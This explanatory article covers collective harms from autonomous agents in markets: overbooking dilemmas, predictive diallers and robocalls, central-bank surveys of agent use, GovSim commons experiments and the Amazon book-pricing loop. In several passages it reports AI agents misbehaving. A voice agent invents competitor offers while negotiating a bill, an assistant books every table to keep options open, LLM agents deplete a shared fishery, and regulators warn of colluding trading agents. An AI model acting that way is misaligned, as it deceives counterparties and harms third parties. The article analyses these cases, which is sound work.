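# Collective harms from autonomous agents that transact in markets

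## Autonomous agents in markets and what counts as a collective harm

Autonomous agents are computer programs that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. In markets they dial sales calls, set prices, trade securities and, more recently, shop and pay on behalf of consumers. Each agent usually serves one owner and interacts with agents that serve others. A collective harm is a loss that results from the combined actions of several agents and that none of their owners intended. One example is the flash crash of May 2010, in which US share prices collapsed and recovered within the hour. Another is robocalls, the automated calls that clog telephone lines.

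An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The principal sets the goal and keeps the gains, but does not always pay all the costs. When an action imposes a cost on people who are not party to it, economists call that cost an externality. Suppose a shop's agent reserves five delivery slots with a courier so that the shop can pick the best one later, then cancels the other four. Vans stand idle, the courier raises its fees, and other customers help pay for a convenience that only the shop enjoyed.

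A price crash causes collective harm when it forces sound firms to sell, drives traders out of the market or gives everyone else a false signal to act on. Trading losses alone don't count, because they are ordinary transfers in which whoever sells low loses what the buyer gains.

### Fixed rules, trial and error, and language models

Agents differ in where their behaviour comes from. A programmer writes every response of a fixed-rule agent in advance, such as selling a share if it falls 2% below its purchase price. Anyone with the code can work out what the agent will do in a given situation, but not what the market will do, because that depends on many other programs whose code they have not seen.

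A learning agent gets a list of possible actions and a measure of success, such as profit, and develops a strategy by trial and error, without a person writing it. It tries actions, records the results, and gradually chooses the more successful ones more often. The results also depend on what rivals do, so when several agents learn in one market, each adapts to rivals whose behaviour is also changing.

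An LLM agent makes decisions with a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Its principal instructs it in ordinary language ("find me a cheaper supplier"). How it behaves in a market depends on the model's training and the wording of the instruction, and it may be spending real money the first time it encounters a particular market. Many principals can also rent the same model from one company, which is a form of monoculture.

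Real products mix these types. For instance, a trading desk might use a language model to write a fixed-rule program. The distinction still matters because an agent's type affects how well anyone could have predicted what it did.

### How sensible choices add up to a loss

The courier example shows the basic mechanism with invented numbers. Two shops, A and B, use the same courier. Each earns 10 a day if both agents book only the slot they need. A shop whose agent books five slots and cancels four gains an extra 3 from a better delivery time. The idle vans cost the courier 4, which it recovers by charging each shop 2.

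| | B books one slot | B books five slots |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one slot** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 8, B earns 11 |
| **A books five slots** | A earns 11, B earns 8 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

If B books one slot, A earns 11 by overbooking and 10 by restraint. If B books five, A earns 9 by overbooking and 8 by restraint. A earns more by overbooking whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both overbook, and each earns 9 when each could have earned 10. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

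All three kinds of agent can end up overbooking. A programmer who does the calculation above will write overbooking into a fixed rule. A learning agent rewarded for its own shop's profit will find that overbooking earns 1 more on average. An LLM agent told to get good delivery times at low cost may well reach the same answer. None of them has made a mistake, and a more capable agent would only reach 9 sooner.

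The incentive to overbook grows with the number of shops. With *n* shops, the courier spreads the cost of each overbooking over all of them, so the shop responsible pays only 4/*n*. Its net gain from overbooking is 3 − 4/*n*, which is 1 with two shops, 2.6 with ten and 2.96 with a hundred. When every shop overbooks, each still earns 9, whatever the number of shops. But a single shop that holds back in a market of a hundred earns about 6, because it pays its share of the other 99 shops' idle vans and gains nothing from overbooking. In general, the trap exists whenever the private gain from an action is smaller than its total cost but larger than the actor's own share of that cost.

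A courier with one customer has no such problem. That shop would gain 3, pay the full 4, and book one slot.

Repeated interaction can make overbooking easier to avoid. Two shops that meet every day can each hold back as long as the other does, and an agent with a memory can follow this rule. This is much harder among a hundred shops that cannot tell who overbooked.

The example changes in a way that matters for later cases if households also use the courier and pay half the cost of the idle vans. Each overbooking then costs each shop only 1. If both shops overbook, each earns 11, which is better than the 10 from restraint, and households lose 4 between them. The shops have no reason to stop and nothing to negotiate about. There is still a net loss, because the idle vans waste 8 and the shops gain only 6 before paying their share of the van costs, but the households that bear it have no agent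 to negotiate for them.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors threats to the whole UK financial system, has applied this reasoning to finance. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that firms' private incentives to deploy agents might leave out costs to others, such as more payments fraud and financial markets more prone to sharp movements.

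### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), written by more than forty researchers, is the broadest attempt to classify these failures. It sorts them by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, a retailer's two purchasing agents might both detect the same shortage and both reorder the stock. Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It includes social dilemmas that involve no hostility, like the one between the two shops. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, and markets are the standard setting for it.

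The payoff table can also illustrate collusion if "books one slot" becomes "keeps its price high" and "books five" becomes "undercuts its rival", with the same numbers. The two sellers again do best together at 10 each, but now their customers pay the higher prices. The outcome of 9 each, which was a waste in the courier example, is what competition is supposed to produce. Making the agents cooperate therefore cannot be a general remedy for collective harm, because whether it helps depends on who else is in the market.

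Hammond and colleagues also point out that agents that serve their principals faithfully can still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Work on making a single system do what its owner intends, the main concern of AI safety research, therefore does not automatically cover the cases discussed here.

The classification is incomplete for our purposes because it describes relations between agents, while many collective harms fall on people who have no agent. Two shops that both profit at the households' expense, for example, have not failed to cooperate and need not be colluding. That harm is better described as an externality.

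Besides the three failures, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, or conditions that can cause those failures. Several are important in markets. "Destabilising dynamics" covers feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another, where each reaction changes the signal that prompts the next. "Network effects" covers errors that spread from agent to agent and failures that hit many agents at once because they are alike. "Selection pressures" covers the way competition can favour bad conduct. For example, the one restrained shop in a hundred, which earns 6, will soon replace its agent or go out of business. "Commitment and trust" covers the difficulty of making a believable promise, such as a promise to book only one slot. "Information asymmetries" arise when one side of a bargain knows something the other doesn't, and "multi-agent security" concerns attacks that exploit connections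 between agents. The remaining factor, "emergent agency", refers to goals or abilities that appear only in a group of agents, and is less directly relevant to ordinary trade.

The researchers acknowledge that these factors overlap, and they say almost nothing about the benefits of multi-agent systems. *New Report*, a summary issued in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, the organisation behind the study, says most of the dynamics have not yet emerged. Feedback loops and correlated trading are among those that have. They predate language models by decades, so the evidence for them is better.

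### Three questions for each case

A case involving several agents is not necessarily a case of collective harm. Three questions help to tell:

1. Did each agent do what its builder meant it to do?
2. Would the harm vanish or shrink if that agent acted alone?
3. Did anyone seek the outcome?

For the clearest collective harms, the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. If a trading program buys when it should sell because of a typing error, the answer to question 1 is no, and the case is at least partly an ordinary software fault. If a shopping agent sends its owner's money to a fraudster, the answer to question 2 is no, because the loss would happen without the other shopping agents. If a trader places fake orders to lure other programs into bad trades, the answer to question 3 is yes, because the trader sought the outcome, and the case is manipulation.

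In practice, a fault in one agent can set off sound reactions in fifty others, and part of the loss is then collective. Question 2 covers harm that shrinks as well as harm that vanishes, because some harm may remain. For example, a single automated dialler annoys the people it rings, but thousands of them also affect whether people answer the telephone at all.

Question 1 is hardest to answer for agents that learn. A builder who rewards a pricing program for making a profit may not foresee that it will settle on high prices. Still, the program used permitted means to pursue the goal it was given, so it makes sense to count it as working as intended. An agent that broke into a competitor's computer to read its prices would not be working as intended. Question 3 is about what people aimed at, which is different from what they could foresee. A firm can know that its conduct will add a little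 to a common problem and go ahead anyway, as the shops in the table do.

### How far agents transact in 2026

Figures for the use of agents vary enormously, mostly because people count different things. The best documented come from a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of 196 firms reported using AI of some kind. Only 105 firms answered the full survey, and 80% of those said they had already deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A further 14% planned to do so within a year (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

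The 80% is much less dramatic than it sounds. It refers to agents that support decisions which people then make and carry out. On the definition at the start of this section, such software is an adviser and not an autonomous agent. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown for the full survey: 46% of respondents had agents that could take actions within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several types.)

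The survey received 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The mix of respondents also changed from the previous survey, so the rise from 75% using AI in 2024 is hard to interpret.

Other surveys give quite different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This means about 58% of all firms surveyed had agents with some autonomy, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK. The samples differ, but a gap this size suggests that the higher figure includes agents working under tight limits. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses a global survey whose results fall somewhere between the two. Over half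 of financial firms were experimenting with agents, and around 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage.

Lewis Silkin notes that fewer than 10% of the UK respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), firms were using the more autonomous systems in trading mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk work, not for fully autonomous trading. The Bank's explanation is that firms find it hard to predict what such systems will do and to set reliable limits on them in markets where conditions change quickly.

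In payments, development of agents is moving faster than deployment. According to Legal 500, the FCA told Parliament in October that applications to its AI testing programmes had risen by roughly 50% in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents. One technical difficulty is that payment systems usually need predictable results, but AI systems are probabilistic, so the same request may not always produce the same action, according to an International Monetary Fund analysis cited by the Bank of England.

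Shopping agents face problems of access before problems of volume. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted third parties' automated access to their customers' accounts. An agent that cannot use its owner's money can compare shops but cannot buy anything. A firm that receives an agent's order also needs to establish which system placed it, for whom, and with what authority.

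The low figures and the official judgement of present risk concern the newer systems, so they do not show that autonomous agents are rare in markets. A survey of AI agents is likely to miss most fixed-rule programs, which have traded shares and dialled telephone numbers for decades.

In the record of its March meeting, published in April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would present systemic risk, meaning a risk to the financial system as a whole. It found little evidence of such AI in core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting, trading and investment. According to the record, a key reason was that firms thought systems that are hard to interpret and predict carried more risk than potential gain in such work. The FPC expected the risk to the financial system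 to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. This reassurance is fairly conditional, because better models would change how firms weigh the risk against the gain.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called on central banks to prevent the next technology surprise from becoming a test of financial stability. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported her saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic. The July report put cyber-attacks first among the dangers of advanced AI and described the other channels as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. But it also said that if models start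 to beat traditional methods in tests, firms may rely on them directly for trading, and their behaviour may become more correlated. The Bank asked whether regulators would be able to see such collective behaviour and contain it.

The concern became more specific in November, when Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning a market's capacity to absorb orders without a large move in price (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, states that UK firms were increasingly adopting agents and that recent incidents had shown a growing risk of agents, alone or in groups, acting against the objectives of their developers and users. Of the three questions, this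 mostly concerns question 1.

In its November assessment of financial stability, the FPC also said that agents acting on similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, Business Quarter reports. This could leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. For example, if a million savers had agents that moved their money to the best interest rate, those agents could drain a bank before its managers could react. The FPC's view of the present risk had changed very little since April, and it still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. To study what might happen if that use grows, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are running Project Logos, a simulated financial market in which LLM agents manage the portfolios.

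## Overuse of shared channels by automated diallers and calling agents

Telephone users share both the lines and the public's willingness to answer calls from unfamiliar numbers. Calling is cheap, and each unwanted call makes the recipient a little less inclined to answer the next one. This is an externality, because the harm falls on the next caller, who may be a doctor. Sales firms have used autonomous software to make calls for decades, so this is one of the oldest cases of agents degrading a resource they all depend on.

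### How a predictive dialler works

Most people don't answer most sales calls, so a worker who dials by hand spends much of the day listening to a ringing tone. A predictive dialler cuts out the waiting. It calls more numbers than it has free workers, betting that some will go unanswered, and it repeats four steps all day:

1. It estimates from recent calls how likely people are to answer, and how soon a worker will be free.
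2. It dials enough numbers to get about one answer for each free worker.
3. It connects the first person who answers to the worker.
4. If more people answer than it has workers, it drops the surplus. Those people hear silence or a click.

When one worker is free, a dialler that aims for one expected answer dials two numbers if people answer half of all calls. Neither person answers in 25% of rounds (0.5 × 0.5), so the worker gets a conversation in 75% of them, and each conversation takes about 2.7 calls on average (2 ÷ 0.75). If people answer only one call in ten, the dialler dials ten numbers. Nobody answers in about 35% of rounds (0.9¹⁰), so the worker gets a conversation in about 65% of them, and each conversation takes about 15.4 calls on average.

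If people answer a share *p* of calls, the dialler tries *n* = 1/*p* numbers, and each conversation takes *n* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) calls.

| Answer rate | Numbers dialled per round | Rounds with a conversation | Calls per conversation | Answers that meet silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 2.7 | 25% |
| 25% | 4 | 68% | 5.9 | 32% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 15.4 | 35% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 31.2 | 36% |

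A worker dialling one number at a time would need only 2 calls per conversation at the highest of these answer rates and 10 at the 10% rate. The additional calls save the firm some wages, but they also cause strangers to answer the phone and hear silence.

Large call centres waste fewer calls. With 100 free workers and a 10% answer rate, the dialler tries 1,000 numbers and gets 100 answers on average. The actual number is usually within about ten of that, so on average only about 4 of the people who answer hear silence, and each conversation takes 10.4 calls. But a large centre still needs about five times as many calls per conversation at a 10% answer rate as at 50%.

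### The loop between dialling and answering

The first step of the procedure creates a feedback loop, because the dialler's own calls affect the answer rate it measures. Suppose many firms each want 100 conversations a day and use the small dialler above. At a 50% answer rate, each firm places about 270 calls a day. If people tire of the calls and the rate falls to 10%, each firm places about 1,540, and the public receives nearly six times as many calls for the same number of conversations. That gives people more reason to ignore the telephone. The software places more calls as soon as its estimate drops, without anyone at the firms having to decide to do so.

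A firm that makes fewer automated calls loses conversations to its rivals and barely changes how often people answer. This is a clear collective harm because the diallers work as intended and no firm wants people to stop answering.

The loop won't necessarily escalate indefinitely, because line charges, wages and call blocking all limit it, and callers can switch to text messages. The arithmetic predicts the direction in which firms push one another, but not how far.

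### Call volumes and unanswered telephones

The best-known US figures are for robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, so they don't directly measure predictive dialling with live staff. Still, a robocaller who wants a thousand people to hear a message must also make more calls when fewer people answer.

Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). YouMail, a company with a call-blocking app, extrapolated that count from calls to its own users. Its later release, *U.S. Robocalls Continue Upward Trend as Consumers Received More Than 4.3 Billion* (2026), gives 4.35 billion for July and 48.7 billion for the preceding twelve months, the lowest twelve-month total since September 2022. *Robocalls*, a background page by EPIC, a US privacy group that campaigns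 against such calls, puts the 2021 total at more than 50 billion. Call volume appears to be high but roughly stable.

Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025), in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, put spam robocalls at a six-year high. The group's 2026 edition reported that scam and unwanted calls had fallen from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds*.

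Some of that fall probably reflects a change in how YouMail, also the source of those figures, classifies calls. After it made the change in May 2026, its estimate of telemarketing and scam calls dropped by 24% in a single month, although total call volume fell by only about 2%.

Blocking software flags numbers that place many calls, so spammers spread their calls over tens of thousands of numbers, a tactic called snowshoeing. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) reports that many legitimate callers, such as those that deliver alerts, now do the same to avoid being labelled as spam. YouMail therefore gives the tactic less weight as a sign of spam. This creates a second feedback loop, in which lawful callers copy the spammers' methods to get past the filters, the filters become worse at telling them apart, and people have even less reason to trust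 an unfamiliar number.

The number of people who have stopped answering is less certain. EPIC cites a survey, without naming or dating it, in which 70% of Americans said they no longer answer calls from numbers they don't recognise. It also says people have missed calls about medical treatment and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, calls from contact tracers.

Hospitals, by contrast, can't ignore calls. Tufts Medical Center in Boston received more than 4,500 robocalls in two hours on 30 April 2018, according to Digital Trends' *Scam robocalls to hospitals could lead to a major health hazard*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. The Moffitt cancer centre received over 6,600 in 90 days, and its security chief estimated that they took up 65 hours of staff time, or about 35 seconds per call. The callers often displayed local numbers, so staff had to treat each one as a possible patient.

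Telephone surveys show the same decline over a longer period. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported in 2019 that the response rate to its telephone polls had fallen from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. That drop means a pollster has to try about 17 numbers per interview instead of about 3. Robocalls can explain only part of the decline, because much of it came before their recent surge and people also refuse surveys for other reasons.

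US complaints about unwanted calls grew by about 26% in 2025, the first increase after three years of decline, KSL reported in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*. In the UK, complaints about automated calls rose from 1,374 in July 2026 to 3,684 in September, the highest level since 2021, the Information Commissioner's Office reported in *Complaints about automated nuisance calls hit five-year high*. Complaint counts depend partly on how many people bother to complain, so they are a poor measure of call volume.

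### Fraud and lawful calling

A lot of this traffic is crime. Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion in 2025 to scammers who pretended to be someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the scammers most often made contact by text message. The victims' losses aren't a collective harm, because the fraudsters intend them. But when people stop answering their phones, that harm is collective even if criminals cause it. Fraudsters don't want it to happen, and it hurts them as much as it hurts legitimate callers such as pharmacies.

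Lawful callers also contribute to this overuse. In YouMail's July estimate, 36% of robocalls were notifications, 15% were payment reminders, and the remaining 49% were telemarketing and scams. Because that last category combines legal telemarketing with scams, some claims about the number of scam calls are inflated. For example, WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Push For Stronger Robocall Protections* repeats a figure of 29.6 billion "scam" robocalls and texts a year. YouMail's figure for scam and unwanted calls in 2025 was 2.5 billion a month, or about 30 billion a year, so the 29.6 billion probably includes ordinary telemarketing.

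Consent that is lawful on paper can still lead to more calls than a person can handle. EPIC describes this problem in lead generation, the business of collecting and selling the details of likely customers. Someone who wants a car insurance quote types their telephone number into a website. The small print says that they agree to robocalls from tens, hundreds or even more than a thousand companies, and the site sells the number to those companies. Two calls from one company would be unremarkable, but if fifty companies each call twice, the customer receives a hundred calls and soon stops answering, even when the insurer with the best offer calls.

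YouMail describes a campaign in May 2026 in which a seller of health plans placed well over 30 million calls from more than 3,000 numbers. YouMail thinks the calls may have been legal, because the recipients may have given their details to insurance comparison sites. Recipients complained that they got several calls a day, even after they asked the caller to stop.

### Callers that can hold a conversation

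A predictive dialler needs people to do the talking, so a firm's payroll limits how many conversations it can have. AI voice agents can talk to everyone who answers, so they don't make the silent calls that happen when more people answer than staff can talk to. They also mean that wages no longer stop a firm from calling everyone.

Calling agents also phone companies on behalf of customers. In Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a reporter spent about an hour cloning her voice and briefing an agent, then had it ask for a lower bill. During the five-minute call, the agent invented cheaper offers from competitors and repeatedly threatened to cancel, but it got no discount. The employee did not appear to suspect that the caller was software. The reporter ended the call because she feared the agent would cancel her internet service, and she noted that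 it would have stayed on the line indefinitely.

An agent's patience matters because waiting times ration customer service. Someone with a trivial question hangs up after ten minutes. Suppose ten employees handle 100 calls an hour at five minutes each, which takes 500 of their 600 minutes. If a quarter of the callers switch to agents that argue for fifteen minutes, the calls take 750 minutes, and the queue grows until some callers give up. People give up before agents do because they value their time, so customers without an agent have a reason to get one.

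It is hard to say whether this is already happening on a large scale. The claims of surging call volumes in the Business Insider article come from ValidSoft, which sells software to detect fake voices, and from an investor in Reality Defender, which sells the same kind of product. Barr (2026) wrote *Five Hidden Costs of Bots in Your Healthcare Contact Center* for another such vendor, Pindrop, and all of its figures are the company's own. Its description of the traffic is more useful than its totals. Automated callers to healthcare centres include doctors' offices checking insurance cover, billing firms, pharmacies and fraudsters. Many centres can't reliably tell them apart, so they ask more security questions. Pindrop estimates that these add 30 to 60 seconds to every legitimate call, which delays real patients and adds $2.8 million to $5.5 million in wages over 10 million calls.

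Medical billing is probably the clearest case of lawful agents overloading phone lines. US clinics call insurers to ask whether a patient has cover or why a claim is late, and some now use agents to make these calls. SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?* describes a flood of such calls and reports that some insurers have begun to refuse them, especially from agents that get lost in menus or drag out the conversation. The article names no insurer. SuperDial also sells billing agents and maintains that insurers still accept its own calls, so this is a company's account of its rivals. The mechanism is still plausible, because each clumsy agent ties up a line and dozens of them can overwhelm a call centre.

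People also use bots to answer their calls. The Congressional Research Service lists Robokiller, an app whose "answer bots" play recordings to waste a caller's time, and Truecaller, whose AI assistant answers and filters calls. Each bot protects its user, but together they can add to the traffic. If people or their bots pick up 10% of calls and half of those answers come from bots, the small dialler in the table needs about 31 calls to reach one person instead of 15.4. When the caller is also software, a call can occupy a line with no person on either end.

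### Reserving every table in town

Agents can exhaust other shared channels in the same way. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to keep their options open for Saturday night. Reservations are free, so the assistant follows the instruction by booking every table in town, planning to cancel all but one. In this extreme version a single assistant does all the damage, so it isn't a collective harm, and restaurants would notice the same name in every book.

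Milder overuse, in which no single assistant does anything outrageous, is harder to spot. Suppose 100 parties want to eat out in a town with 200 restaurant tables. If each party's assistant books one table, everyone eats and half the tables stay free. If each tries to book three, the first 66 take 198 tables and the next one gets the last two. The other 33 parties find nothing, while 133 tables stand empty unless the assistants cancel in time. The parties who missed out will probably tell their assistants to book earlier and to book more tables next time.

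Before AI assistants, the trouble of making several phone calls kept most people from reserving tables at several restaurants and using only one. Agents remove this unplanned limit. Restaurants can require deposits instead, but then diners who book only the table they intend to use have to pay them too.

### Experiments with a shared fishery

LLM agents might learn to hold back when a resource can run out. Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) using GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can take 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, without depleting a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery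 collapses. The other versions apply the same mathematics to pasture and clean river water.

Eight of the thirteen models in the main results failed to sustain the resource for the full twelve months in any of their fifteen runs. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it in 53.3% of runs. In the worst cases, the five agents emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each, when a year of restraint would have given them 120 each.

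The researchers attribute much of the failure to poor foresight. When they asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at predicting what others would do survived longer. In the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time, overuse rose by 22% when agents couldn't communicate. Adding one newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit lowered GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

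Average survival rose by four months, a large effect, when the researchers added a sentence telling agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The idea comes from the moral question "What if everybody does that?" However, the sentence also stated the sustainable amount, so it helped the agents with the arithmetic as well as giving them a moral reason to hold back.

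These models are now old, and later work suggests that ability matters. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could cooperate even without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave similarly. The study used only three runs per setting, so its exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern.

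Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave eight newer models, most of them small or mid-sized, the power to make laws. Agents wrote rules as short programs, such as a cap on catches, and voted on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. When the lake could supply plenty, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75.0% with self-made laws. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.211), so the benefit is uncertain. (The starvation rule also makes these percentages unsuitable for comparison with those of the original GovSim.)

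The benefit of laws nearly disappeared under scarcity. When the lake could sustain only 28 units a round and the five agents needed 35, starvation-free survival was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed removing a member, which would have reduced demand, but then voted the proposal down. A reserve of 100 units in the common treasury raised survival to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared it and kept everyone alive.

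GovSim is a more favourable setting for restraint than the telephone network. Its five agents see one another's catches and meet every month to talk. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that they also have equal rights to the resource. Diallers that belong to thousands of firms have none of these advantages, so better foresight would give them much less reason to hold back than it gives GovSim's agents.

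### Rules on silence, consent and caller identity

The most direct rule on predictive diallers limits abandoned calls. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule, a firm abandons a call if no salesperson comes on the line within two seconds of the recipient's greeting. Firms avoid penalties if they abandon no more than 3% of answered calls in each 30-day period of a campaign and meet other conditions, such as playing a message that identifies the seller. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also used a 3% threshold, measured daily, in its guidance on silent and abandoned calls. It removed the threshold in 2017 so that firms would stop treating it as an allowance.

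In the toy dialler, a 3% limit on silent calls forces a firm with one worker to go back to dialling one number at a time, because at a 10% answer rate even dialling two leaves 5% of answers in silence. A centre with 100 free workers can comply by dialling about 980 numbers instead of 1,000. The limit therefore protects people from silent calls but does very little to reduce the number of calls, and it has no effect on AI voices, because one is always available when someone answers.

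Consent rules address volume more directly. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires prior consent for non-emergency autodialled or recorded-voice calls to mobile telephones, and written consent if the calls advertise something. The law has two gaps. First, EPIC explains that in 2021 the Supreme Court accepted a narrow definition of an autodialler that depends on a random or sequential number generator, so software that works through a customer list, as many predictive diallers do, may fall outside it. Second, consent can pass from firm to firm. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, tried to close this gap with a rule requiring separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025, days before it was due to take effect, and the FCC formally repealed it in July.

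The FCC has also made it harder to fake a number. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's telephone company digitally signs a call and grades how sure it is that the caller has the right to use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature and can block the call or label it as likely spam. Large carriers have put the system on over 95% of their networks, but only about 45% of all calls carry the highest grade, according to the Congressional Research Service. Smaller companies lag far behind. The share of companies that had fully installed the system fell from 47% in 2024 to 44% in September 2025, CBS News reported, and US PIRG's 2026 count was 4,853 out of 11,467, or 42%.

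Even if every call were signed, that would solve only part of the problem. A signature shows who may use a number, but not why they are calling or how many others they have called. A lawful firm that rents 10,000 numbers can sign every call it makes. Authentication addresses impersonation, which is mostly a fraud problem, and helps with overuse only indirectly.

Enforcement is uneven too. The FCC can bar a telephone company from the US network, and in August 2025 it removed almost 1,400 companies from the database that others must check before they accept calls. But it can't go to court to collect its own fines, and in 2023 neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the penalties imposed that year. Some telephone companies earn money from the traffic. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of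 state attorneys general asked the FCC to make telephone companies vet the firms whose calls they carry. Such a rule would put pressure on businesses that regulators can find, which is sensible because many of the illegal callers are abroad.

The main US measure on AI voices is an FCC ruling of February 2024, which declared that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 Act, so callers generally need consent to use them. A firm that replaces its sales staff with AI voices therefore comes under the consent rule even if its dialler falls outside the Supreme Court's definition. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers disclose their use of AI, both when they ask for consent and at the start of the call. The QUIET Act, a bill before Congress in May 2026, would require disclosure for robocalls in which AI imitates a person. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on stricter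 checks by telephone companies on their customers before letting them place calls.

Disclosure would help people decide whether to stay on the line, but it wouldn't reduce the number of calls. The consent rules mainly protect consumers. The Congressional Research Service notes that businesses have protection mostly for their mobile telephones, so the ruling does little to protect an insurer's switchboard from large numbers of calls from billing agents. The insurer can refuse these calls, at the risk of turning away clinics with real questions, or it can give the agents another way to get the answer. SuperDial says its software looks up cover and claims electronically first and calls only when it needs a person to confirm something. If insurers made more of that information available electronically, agents would have less reason to call.

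## Price feedback loops and the 2010 flash crash

When programs base their prices on each other's, a small change can feed back and grow. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book above $23 million this way. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more programs and a more complicated feedback loop. US share prices fell about five percentage points in roughly five minutes, then recovered most of that loss within 15 minutes.

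### Two booksellers on Amazon

A researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Eisen checked the prices every day and worked out the rule behind each.

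Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's (The Register, 2011). The product of the two multipliers is 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten such rounds turn $2,198,177.95 into about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) dates to 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) confirms that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. At 27% a day, a $50 book would reach $2.2 million in about 45 days.

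Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath's program charged slightly less than its rival, which would normally win the customer who wanted the cheapest new copy. Bordeebook's program charged more, probably because bordeebook didn't own the book, according to Eisen, whom Lu quotes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Bordeebook had better customer ratings than profnath, so it could attract a buyer at a higher price, buy profnath's copy and send it on. The extra 27% would cover its costs. If profnath had charged a fixed $40, bordeebook's price would have stayed at $50.82.

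Suppose one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's. Each full round multiplies both prices by *ab*, so a price that starts at *p* reaches *p*(*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The price grows exponentially if *ab* is greater than 1, stays constant if *ab* equals 1, and shrinks towards zero if *ab* is less than 1. For example, if both sellers had charged 0.9983 times the other's price, the price would have halved about every 200 days until one of the programs reached its minimum price. With three or more sellers in a ring, the same test applies to the product of all their multipliers.

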